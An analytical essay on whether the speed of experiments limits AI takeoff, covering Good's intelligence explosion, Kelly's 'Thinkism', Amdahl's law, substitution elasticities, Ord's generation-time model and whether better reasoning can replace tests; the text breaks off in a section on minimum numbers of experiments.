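# Does the speed of experiments limit AI takeoff?

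## What does it mean to say that experiments limit AI takeoff?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject call a takeoff fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) compares an AI that needs five years to double its intelligence with one that needs two months. Governments and companies have some time to adapt in the five-year case, but very little in the two-month case.

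One reason to expect a slow takeoff is that an AI system still has to test its ideas, however quickly it thinks. Some tests take seconds, but others take years, and it isn't obvious that faster thinking would shorten those.

### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to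 make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

"Intelligence explosion" still means roughly what Good meant by it, a takeoff driven by AI systems that design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. A software-only intelligence explosion is a narrower version that relies on better algorithms alone, while the stock of computer chips stays the same.

Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine will produce a better successor, but no reason to think that this will take a week rather than ten years. The time from one machine to its successor is the generation time. Later definitions often specify a speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an explosion in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Loosemore and Goertzel, however, would accept even a century-long climb to a thousand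 times human intelligence as an explosion of sorts. Somebody who thinks that experiments are slow can therefore agree with Good about where the process ends up but reject the claim that it gets there "fairly rapidly".

In the introduction to the same paper, Good wrote that the design of an ultraintelligent machine would depend on successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He did not suppose that machines would improve by pure thought, though he doesn't mention experiments in the famous passage about the explosion, a little further on.

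### What counts as an experiment

An experiment is any test whose result the tester cannot get by reasoning alone. The definition is wide because the people who argue about takeoff have very different tests in mind. It includes laboratory assays, drug trials in patients, simulations, and training runs, which are the long computations in which AI models learn from data. A programmer who trains a small model to see whether a new method helps is doing an experiment, even if it happens entirely on a computer.

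How long a set of experiments takes depends on whether they can run at the same time. Suppose a gardener wants to know which of twenty kinds of tomato does best against a shady wall. She plants all twenty in spring and has her answer by autumn. Experiments that run at the same time like this are called parallel experiments, and twenty take no longer than one.

Now suppose she wants to breed a better tomato. She crosses two plants, waits for the fruit, sows the seed the next spring, and crosses the best of the offspring. These experiments are serial because each has to wait for the result of the one before, so five rounds take five summers. A bigger garden gives her more plants to choose from in each round, but neither a bigger garden nor faster thinking makes a round shorter. Loosemore and Goertzel make the same point with the example of pregnancy, since nine women cannot produce a baby in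 one month.

### The objection, step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument that experiments limit takeoff goes like this:

1. Progress in AI, or in any other technology, needs new evidence: facts that nobody has yet and that nobody could work out from the facts already known.
2. New evidence comes from experiments.
3. Many experiments run at a pace set by nature or by institutions. A tumour grows at its own rate, and an ethics board meets when it meets.
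4. So a thinker that gets faster and faster soon spends nearly all its time waiting for results, and making it faster still changes very little.

Apart from I-beams and bridges, nobody seriously disputes that evidence comes from experiments, if we define experiments as broadly as above. Plain observation, such as astronomers watching the sky, is an exception, but observers also have to wait for events to happen. The other steps in the argument are easier to dispute.

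How much experiments limit AI takeoff depends partly on how much new evidence progress requires. The existing scientific literature may contain many answers that nobody has had the time or ability to extract, and a very good reasoner might make a lot of progress with those before it needed new measurements.

The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion, because many experiments could be slow without the ones a takeoff depends on being slow. Someone could accept that every cancer trial takes years and still deny that this affects an AI system that improves by rewriting its own training code. A defender of the argument has to show that AI cannot get from human level to far beyond it without slow experiments.

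Even if experiments do limit the speed of AI takeoff, we would still not know how high that limit is. A research programme that spent nearly all its time waiting for results could still move much faster than today's, if today's researchers are slow to decide what to test and to understand the results.

### Where the objection came from

The best-known statement of the objection is a short essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, *Thinkism* (2008). *Thinkism* attacks the idea of the Singularity, a name that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularized for a coming burst of machine-driven progress, so fast that people cannot foresee what lies beyond it. Kelly quotes a scenario that was circulating among believers at the time. In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to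 design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers a set of proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

Kelly argues that the story rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work". He calls the underlying belief thinkism, the idea that thinking hard enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He argues that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything ever published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Nor could it produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Research on living things is even slower, since most experiments take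 years, months, or at the very least days.

Kelly picked a good scenario to criticize, because its own timings support his argument. The thinking takes hours and the courier takes two days, so most of the elapsed time is already spent waiting. The scenario also assumes that the proteins work the first time. If the design needed fifty attempts, one after another, each with a two-day delivery, the scenario would take more than three months, with almost none of that time spent thinking.

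Still, the essay's conclusion is stronger than its argument supports. Kelly tells readers that they need not worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, but he argues only that there would be no instant discoveries in the hours, days or first year after a superhuman AI appears. That doesn't rule out a Singularity later in their lifetimes. He accepts that such an AI could speed up science, and hopes that it would do so significantly, but he never estimates by how much. His examples also come from biology and physics. He doesn't ask how long it takes to test an improvement to an AI program, though those tests would come first in an intelligence explosion.

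Kelly anticipates one of the obvious replies, that an AI could experiment on a simulated cell instead of a real one. He agrees that simulations can run many times faster than the things they imitate. But he says somebody has to check the simulation against the real cell, and that check runs at the cell's pace.

That puts Kelly closer to his opponents than the tone of his essay suggests. In *The coming technological singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge based the case for very rapid progress on the speed of trial and error. He wrote that animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which can try something out only in the real world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By the same reasoning, machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. Vinge and Kelly both think that progress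 goes about as fast as ideas can be tried, but they disagree about how much of the trying can happen inside a computer. That seems to me the most useful way to read the whole dispute.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, put the question more neutrally a few years later. He had come away from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident people were about the speed of self-improvement, even though some expected it to outrun society's ability to adapt and others expected it to leave time for many rival superintelligences. So he asked the members of the Extropy email list, a long-running forum for futurists, what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore and Goertzel reproduce his seven candidates:

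- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, which he glossed as "experimentation, interacting with an environment"
- the complexity of software
- the hardware that AI demands, against the hardware available
- bandwidth, meaning how much data can move between or within machines
- delays due to the speed of light

Sandberg did not rank these. He said that many more could be added, and asked how anyone could find out which is the most limiting. I think this improves on Kelly, because slow experiments only set the pace of a takeoff if nothing else is slower. A shortage of chips or money might limit progress long before the wait for results does, and speeding up experiments could then leave the pace unchanged.

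Goertzel and Loosemore wrote their article to rebut every item on the list. On experiments, they argued mainly that a more intelligent experimenter would find faster ones. Yet their headline estimate depends on a large assumption. They say an AI a thousand times as intelligent as a human might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year, "assuming that the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor".

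### Three questions in one

Much of the confusion comes from asking about "progress" in general. There are at least three separate questions. Does the speed of experiments limit:

- (a) better AI software?
- (b) more and better chips?
- (c) new medicines, materials and machines?

It is easy to move from a claim about one field to a claim about another. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) went directly from machine design to all of science, writing that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow and "all the problems of science and technology" would pass to machines. Kelly does the opposite, inferring from the slowness of medicine that everything a superhuman AI might do would be slow.

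For software, the typical experiment is a training run, and how long it takes depends heavily on how much computing power the developer can spare. For chips, some delays are similar and others are much longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops by which AI could improve AI: software, chip technology (better designs and processes) and chip production (more factories). They expect AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because it only requires training a new model. Chip production probably comes last and has the longest delays, because it requires building new factories. If the software loop is strong enough to sustain an intelligence explosion by itself, slow construction hardly matters at the start. If it isn't, an explosion might still happen through chip technology,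 or through all three loops together, and then the longer delays would matter.

Kelly's argument is strongest for medicines, materials and machines. These are mostly things that AI produces, rather than part of the process by which AI improves, so one could consistently expect a fast takeoff in AI itself followed by a long wait for cures. However, a better chip may need a new material or manufacturing machine, which somebody has to test in the physical world. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of an AI trying to move itself onto faster hardware, which would need a hardware laboratory and might have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow.

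The answers to (a), (b) and (c) may well differ, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, we can learn little about training runs from a drug trial that takes ten years. Even if an AI doubles the speed of software research, it may not be able to double the speed of any work in a hospital.

### Four ways round the delay

People who expect experiments to matter less than Kelly thought have proposed four ways an AI could shorten the wait for experimental results. It could reason better from the evidence it has, and so need fewer experiments. It could test its ideas in a computer simulation that runs faster than the real thing. It could speed up physical tests with robots, quicker instruments or smaller samples. Or it could run more tests at once.

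The tomato breeder could use all four. She could study genetics and choose her crosses well enough to finish in three rounds instead of five. She could model the plants on a computer and grow only the most promising, if the model is accurate enough. She could grow them under lamps in a heated greenhouse and perhaps fit two or three generations into a year. Or she could plant a whole field, which would give her thousands of offspring to choose from each summer but wouldn't reduce the number of summers she needs.

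## How much can slow experiments hold back a fast thinker?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The staff spend 60 days thinking, which includes planning, coding and interpreting results, and 40 days waiting for tests to finish. If an AI system that thinks 1,000 times faster did the same project, it would finish the thinking in about an hour and a half but would still wait 40 days for the tests.

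The project now takes 40.06 days, so it runs 2.5 times as fast as before. An AI that thought only ten times faster than the staff would have finished in 46 days, so making it another hundred times faster saves less than a week.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, which can share out some parts of a calculation but not others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, gives his law in this form:

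$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

$S$ is the overall speed-up, $p$ is the share of the original time that gets faster, and $N$ is how many times faster it gets. As $N$ grows, $p/N$ approaches zero and $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$. In the 100-day project $p$ is 0.6, so faster thinking can't speed up the project by more than 2.5 times. A hundredfold speed-up would require cutting the waiting from 40 days to at most one.

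Sceptics often apply Amdahl's law to AI. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, where manufacturers also have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. Even perfect AI would then make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the law to institutional delays, such as legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, visas and peer review. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a similar objection in its title to a well-known scenario of very fast takeoff.

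The law is arithmetic, so the disagreement is about its inputs. Duraisamy's 30% is a guess, and he calls his analysis simplistic. The waiting time may also shrink. Suppose the AI in the 100-day project chooses its tests well enough to need only a quarter as many, and each test runs five times faster. Needing fewer tests cuts the wait from 40 days to ten, and running them faster cuts it to two. The whole project then takes 2.06 days, a speed-up of about 49 times.

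Faster thinking alone gives a speed-up of 2.5. Fewer and faster tests, with people still doing the thinking, cut the project from 100 days to 62, a speed-up of 1.6. Together, the two changes give a speed-up of 49, rather than the 4 you would get by multiplying their separate effects, because each removes the delay that limited the other. Measuring either improvement in isolation will therefore underestimate their combined effect. This calculation assumes that better reasoning can cut the number of tests that far, which has to be tested against evidence.

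The faster project still spends two of its 2.06 days waiting for tests. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the same takeoff scenario, grants that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for their slowness, but argues that "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link".

Amdahl's law also leaves out what the AI does while it waits. At 1,000 times human speed, 40 days amount to about 110 years of thought, which the AI could spend on other projects. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law that *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites. Extra processors can solve more problems in the same time, even if they can't solve one problem much faster. Or the AI could spend that time on the project it is waiting for, and learn enough from the last test to skip the next one. In Amdahl's law, thinking and testing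 are separate blocks of time, so more thinking can't reduce the amount of testing.

### When thinking can replace tests

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. For research that uses thinking $T$ and experiments $E$, with equal weight on each, it looks like this:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

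$Y$ is the pace of progress. All three quantities equal 1 today. The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula involves division by zero, so economists use its limit, the square root of $T \times E$.

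The table holds experiments at today's level and increases only the thinking. Each entry is a multiple of today's pace.

| Elasticity | Thinking × 2 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 270 | 250,000 | none |

The ceiling appears whenever the elasticity is below 1, because $\rho$ is then negative. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as thinking grows, its term in the formula shrinks toward zero and only the experiments term is left. With $E$ at 1, the pace can't rise above $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8, and more than half a million at 0.95. We therefore can't infer from a ceiling alone that progress will be slow.

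Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula. With an elasticity of 0.5 and weights of 0.6 on thinking and 0.4 on experiments, it becomes the formula for the 100-day project, with the same limit of 2.5. People who apply Amdahl's law to research are therefore assuming an elasticity of 0.5, usually without saying so.

An elasticity above 1 is the mathematical version of what Kelly called thinkism. At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory that ran no experiments would still make progress, at a quarter of the pace $T$. At 1 or below, it would make no progress. At exactly 1, however, more thinking can speed up progress without limit as long as the laboratory runs some experiments. So if Kelly is right that science cannot do without experiments, the elasticity is at most 1, but enough thinking might still speed up progress a thousandfold.

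Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI progress with a fixed stock of chips, reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a ceiling of five or six. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two versions of the formula for AI laboratories and got conflicting answers.

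Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the estimates from other industries here. One is that economists typically measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only a factor of two or so, and a takeoff would multiply thinking by far more than that. As the first column of the table shows, a laboratory that doubles its thinking raises its pace by 39% at an elasticity of 0.8 and by 41% at an elasticity of 1. Real data are rarely clean enough to tell those apart, but after a millionfold increase in thinking, the laboratory would work 14 times faster than today at an elasticity of 0.8 and 1,000 times faster at an elasticity of 1.

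The estimates also count only additional workers, not workers who become cleverer or think faster. They tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a large increase in labour, but later invent ways of working that suit it. According to the note, fast-thinking AI might reorganize in this way in days or weeks. That is more plausible for a computer program than for a laboratory, where reorganizing involves physical work.

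The formula also doesn't include time. $E$ is the quantity of experiments, whether serial or parallel, so five plots of tomatoes in one summer count the same as five generations over five summers. That difference in time matters a great deal in an intelligence explosion.

### Why a loop of fixed length never reaches infinity

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined what happens when the feedback takes time. Many recent models of AI improving AI use an equation like this one, where $A$ is capability:

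$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, and it depends on how high capability already is. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If $r$ is greater than 1, the doubling time shrinks as capability rises. For example, with $r = 2$, $k = 1$, a starting capability of 1, and time measured in years, capability doubles in the first six months, again in the next three, and again in the next month and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into one year, and capability goes to infinity at the end of that year.

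Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. A model with a singularity can still describe part of the growth in capability, but it must stop being accurate at some point before the singularity.

The equation reaches infinity because every gain immediately contributes to the next one. Real feedback arrives in steps. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. Those steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

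In the stepwise version of the example above, capability grows by its own square once a year. Over five years it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version is infinite by the end of the first year, when this one has reached only 2. The stepwise growth is still very fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of loops can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds for any loop of fixed length, no matter how quickly the gains increase.

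This is why Ord separates the generation time, the time needed to complete one loop, from the better-known doubling time. In the fifth year of the example, capability doubles almost 11 times, so the doubling time has shrunk to about 34 days, while the generation time is still a year. Shrinking doubling times show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

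### Ord's two conditions

Generation times can also shrink, as better AI speeds up the work. Ord proves that capability then reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the loops, added together, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner could complete infinitely many ever-shorter steps.
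- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the loops go on. This is the boundlessness condition.

The first condition requires more than loop times that shrink towards zero. Loops of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, add up to 24 months. Loops of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, where the nth loop takes 1/n of a year, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first hundred take about five years, and only finitely many finish by any given date.

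A surplus on one condition also can't make up for a shortfall on the other. In one of Ord's examples, the loops shrink in that second, too gradual way, while capability multiplies by $2^A$ with each loop. Capability rises at an almost unimaginable rate, but there is no singularity. In another, the loops shrink very slightly faster and each adds less capability than the last ($1/n$ on the $n$th loop), yet capability does reach infinity.

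If every loop includes an experiment that nobody can shorten below some minimum, even an hour, then infinitely many loops would take infinite time and a singularity is impossible. This is a rigorous form of Kelly's objection, but it proves much less than he claimed.

An early model shows what growth looks like without any such minimum. Ray Solomonoff was one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, computing costs would halve in two years instead of four. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists, who would cut costs faster still. In equations:

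$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, measured so that the human community is 1, and $x is the computing power that a dollar buys. $R$ is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and Solomonoff set $a$ so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years. If $R$ is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists provide. The community then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If $R$ is a tenth, this takes about 11 years, and if $R$ is a hundredth, a little over 21.

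Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he instead predicted at least hundredfold growth over the 11 years.

The equations leave out the making and testing of chips. Doubling the number of researchers halves the whole time from one generation of computers to the next, including any time the new chips spend in a factory. In terms of Amdahl's law, Solomonoff set $p$ to 1. Ord calls the model instructive but lists three obstacles: each improvement in chips has needed more labour and capital than the one before, physics sets an ultimate limit, and there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation.

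### How fast can a loop with a floor go?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that could contribute to an explosion take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself. Others take months, such as developing better training methods, or decades, such as replacing the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

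Suppose capability doubles with each loop and the loop time halves, starting from 12 months, until it hits a floor of one month. The first four loops take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 22.5 months capability is 16 times its starting level. Another halving would make the loop shorter than a month, so every later loop takes exactly one month. Growth is then exponential, with capability doubling 12 times a year, a 4,096-fold increase.

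Without the floor there would have been a singularity at month 24. With it, capability at month 24 is 32 times the starting level. The size of the floor makes an enormous difference after that:

| Shortest possible loop | Doublings a year at the floor | Capability after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 8 times the start |
| 6 months | 2 | 32 times |
| 3 months | 4 | 256 times |
| 1 month | 12 | about 131,000 times |

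All four rows obey the theorem, and none contains a singularity. Somebody who lived through the last one would probably not find that reassuring.

A modest speed-up on one project can make a large difference when the results compound. Amdahl's law gives the minimum time for a single loop, which is the waiting that remains once thinking takes no time. Suppose the 100-day project were one loop, and each loop doubled capability. People working at their normal pace would multiply capability about 13-fold in a year. An infinitely fast thinker would still need 40 days per loop. That is only 2.5 times as fast, but it allows nine loops a year, which would multiply capability more than 500-fold.

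Ord expects a real explosion to go through similar phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off near some upper limit. In the example with the one-month floor, the faster-than-exponential phase is over in less than two years.

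Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets a similar speed limit from a continuous equation with a built-in delay. He calculates a reproduction number, which compares how much further progress each improvement makes possible with how quickly research gets harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. But each cycle can multiply them by at most the reproduction number, however much research effort goes in. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, they can at most double every six months.

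Even with such a limit, takeoff can be very abrupt if each round of improvements brings a large enough gain. In the most extreme of Burtsev's scenarios, improvements take half a year to feed back into research, yet AI goes from his threshold for broad human competence to his threshold for superhuman ability in 0.45 years. Without feedback, the same transition takes 72 years. The scenario illustrates a possibility and is not a forecast, because Burtsev had no data for setting the strength of the feedback.

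### What the models leave out

The length of the shortest possible loop determines almost everything in the table above, but we can't derive it from Ord's mathematics and have to study particular experiments to find it. The theorem also doesn't determine how much each loop achieves. The example assumed a doubling every time, but later loops may achieve less if good ideas get harder to find. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is only linear if each loop adds the same amount.

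The substitution table has the opposite bias, because it held experiments fixed while thinking grew a millionfold. More capable AI should earn money, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which that money buys more computing power for experiments. This could raise the ceiling, but only as fast as companies can build the extra computing capacity.

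The word "doubles" is also difficult to interpret because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Taking a logarithm doesn't change whether growth reaches a singularity, but switching between a narrow measure and a broad one can, because an AI could become perfect at one kind of task and remain poor at others.

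Ord warns that researchers can't determine whether an explosion is under way just by watching AI progress, because his conditions concern the whole future course of the loop and any measurement covers only a short stretch. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month forever, there would never be a singularity, even though the first few months would look like the beginning of one. Near the borderline, very small differences also change the outcome, and present measures of intelligence are far too rough to detect them.

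Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculated that each point would have to add at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They roughly estimated that each point had added about 9% since AI coding agents arrived, and they thought the figure had been rising.

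If Ord is right, a figure below the threshold is some evidence against an explosion, and one above it would be some evidence for one, but neither is conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary "growth spurt". For example, training a model might require two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, and the acceleration would stop there.

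Ord also suggests measuring the loop itself, and thinks it may be good policy to require leading AI developers to report their current generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

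## Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Much of the 49-fold speed-up in the example of the 100-day project depended on the AI needing only a quarter as many tests. It might manage that by finding answers in existing evidence, or by choosing tests that each reveal more.

### Answers in old evidence

People often have everything they need for a discovery long before anyone makes it, as the futurist Michael Anissimov argued in *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's essay. The Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew in one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. Anissimov suggested that the right genius could have made these discoveries much sooner.

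Perhaps so, but a Roman with the idea of a balloon would still have had to find out which cloth leaked. The genius would have saved the centuries before the first test, but not the time spent testing. The time before the first test is nearly all of the delay for a device as easy to test as a balloon, but it might be only a small part for a cancer drug.

Anissimov also argues that a good enough mind needs surprisingly little information. In one study, half of the participants recognized Napoleon from a six-by-seven-pixel picture containing about 168 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only had to pick out a familiar face, which takes about 20 bits even for someone who knows a million faces. Nobody could have learned the colour of his eyes from the same picture.

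General relativity is another example, from *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI. Einstein's theory wasn't tested on new data for eight years, until British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun in May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait didn't delay science, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right.

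Einstein had good evidence before the eclipse. He started from the old observation that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. He also had evidence from Mercury, whose orbit slowly rotates. Even with the pull of the other planets included, Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained, about a hundredth of a degree. An earlier version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 arcseconds, but his 1915 equations gave 43, and they contained no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit.

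According to Yudkowsky and Soares, scientists gave him too little credit for this because the measurements were older than the theory. They think insisting on new data protects people against hindsight and cheating, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need that protection.

The eclipse tested a different prediction, the angle by which the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Astronomers were choosing between three values for light passing the Sun's edge: zero, 0.87 arcseconds (if Newton's gravity pulls on light as it does on everything else) and Einstein's 1.75. The photographs favoured 1.75, though with large errors. Anyone already convinced of Einstein's theory by Mercury's orbit learned little from them.

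However, the gap is eight years only if we count from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction of about half the right amount. He doubled it when he completed the theory in 1915, less than four years before the test. German astronomers had travelled to the Crimea to photograph an eclipse in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped them. If they had succeeded, they would have found that his prediction was wrong. Einstein corrected it by reasoning, without eclipse data, but anyone who trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have accepted the wrong amount.

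Yudkowsky and Soares also chose general relativity as an example after it had succeeded. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating where an unseen planet must be, and in 1846 astronomers looked there and found Neptune. In 1859 he explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with another unseen planet that became known as Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist. The two arguments were similar, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out which one was right.

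Yudkowsky and Soares add that a faster civilization could have tested relativity sooner, for instance by comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. The comparison takes less than a day once the satellites are in orbit, but nobody had satellites in 1915, and developing the rockets to launch them took decades and many failures.

The wait for the eclipse was also harmless because few technologies needed general relativity before satellite navigation. But in a feedback loop like the one Ord describes, an eight-year test would add eight years to the generation time.

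### Getting more out of each test

Once the old evidence runs out, a good reasoner can still test more cleverly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could:

- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable test
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards
- build a tool that does the experiments faster
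- build a device that works whichever theory is true, and skip the test

Smaller experiments are often faster. Anissimov imagines replacing the weights that Galileo supposedly dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a speck of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall from the top of the tower takes more than three seconds, but a fall of one millimetre takes about 14 milliseconds, so an experimenter could repeat the small version over 200 times during one drop of the large one. Shrinking an experiment doesn't speed up every process, though, since a cell takes just as long to divide in a smaller dish.

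Running unreliable tests in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose a reliable test takes a month, while a quick one takes a day and is wrong 10% of the time. If you run seven quick tests at once and take the majority result, you get an answer in a day that is wrong about once in 370 times. But this only works if the tests' errors are independent. If all the tests use mice, and the drug affects mice differently from people, they will all give the same wrong answer, no matter how many you run.

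Combining tests can reduce the number needed. Suppose you want to weigh four objects on a two-pan balance with random errors. Weighing each object four times and averaging the results halves the typical error but takes 16 weighings. You could instead put all four objects on the balance every time, first all on the left, then two on each side in the three possible ways. Adding and subtracting the four readings gives every object's weight as accurately as the 16 separate weighings. This works because weights add up. But four drugs in one patient may interact, and the experimenter then needs more tests to find out how.

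As an example of a faster tool, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs from a single order, or one that takes instructions by radio. Designing such a bacterium would presumably take experiments too, so it would save time overall only if it sped up enough later work to make up for them.

They give the GPS satellites as an example of a device that works either way, and say the satellites had one clock that allowed for relativity and one that did not. The usual history is slightly different. Engineers gave a test satellite, launched in 1977, a relativity correction that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, saw the clock drift by roughly the amount Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched it on. The flexible design let the engineers launch before they knew whether the clock needed the correction, but they still tested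 it.

Preparing for every possibility also quickly becomes impractical. Each unknown yes/no fact doubles the number of situations a device has to work in, so ten such facts mean 1,024 situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer better evidence when they compare software with space probes. Programmers can run unfinished code at almost no cost, so they constantly test it and fix whatever breaks. Space engineers can't launch an unfinished probe, so they spend years getting the design right. They also include general-purpose instruments that let them carry out new experiments without launching another probe. People evidently think more per test when tests are expensive, and an AI could do those years of thinking much faster. But even space engineers spend a good part of those years testing the hardware on the ground by shaking, heating and freezing it.

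### How few tests could be enough?

Information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned from a message, gives a minimum number of experiments. Suppose an AI has a million candidate designs for some part and knows that exactly one of them works. If it tries them one at a time, it will need 500,000 attempts on average. If a test could instead show whether the working design is in a chosen half of the list, 20 tests would be enough, because each would halve the list and $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576.

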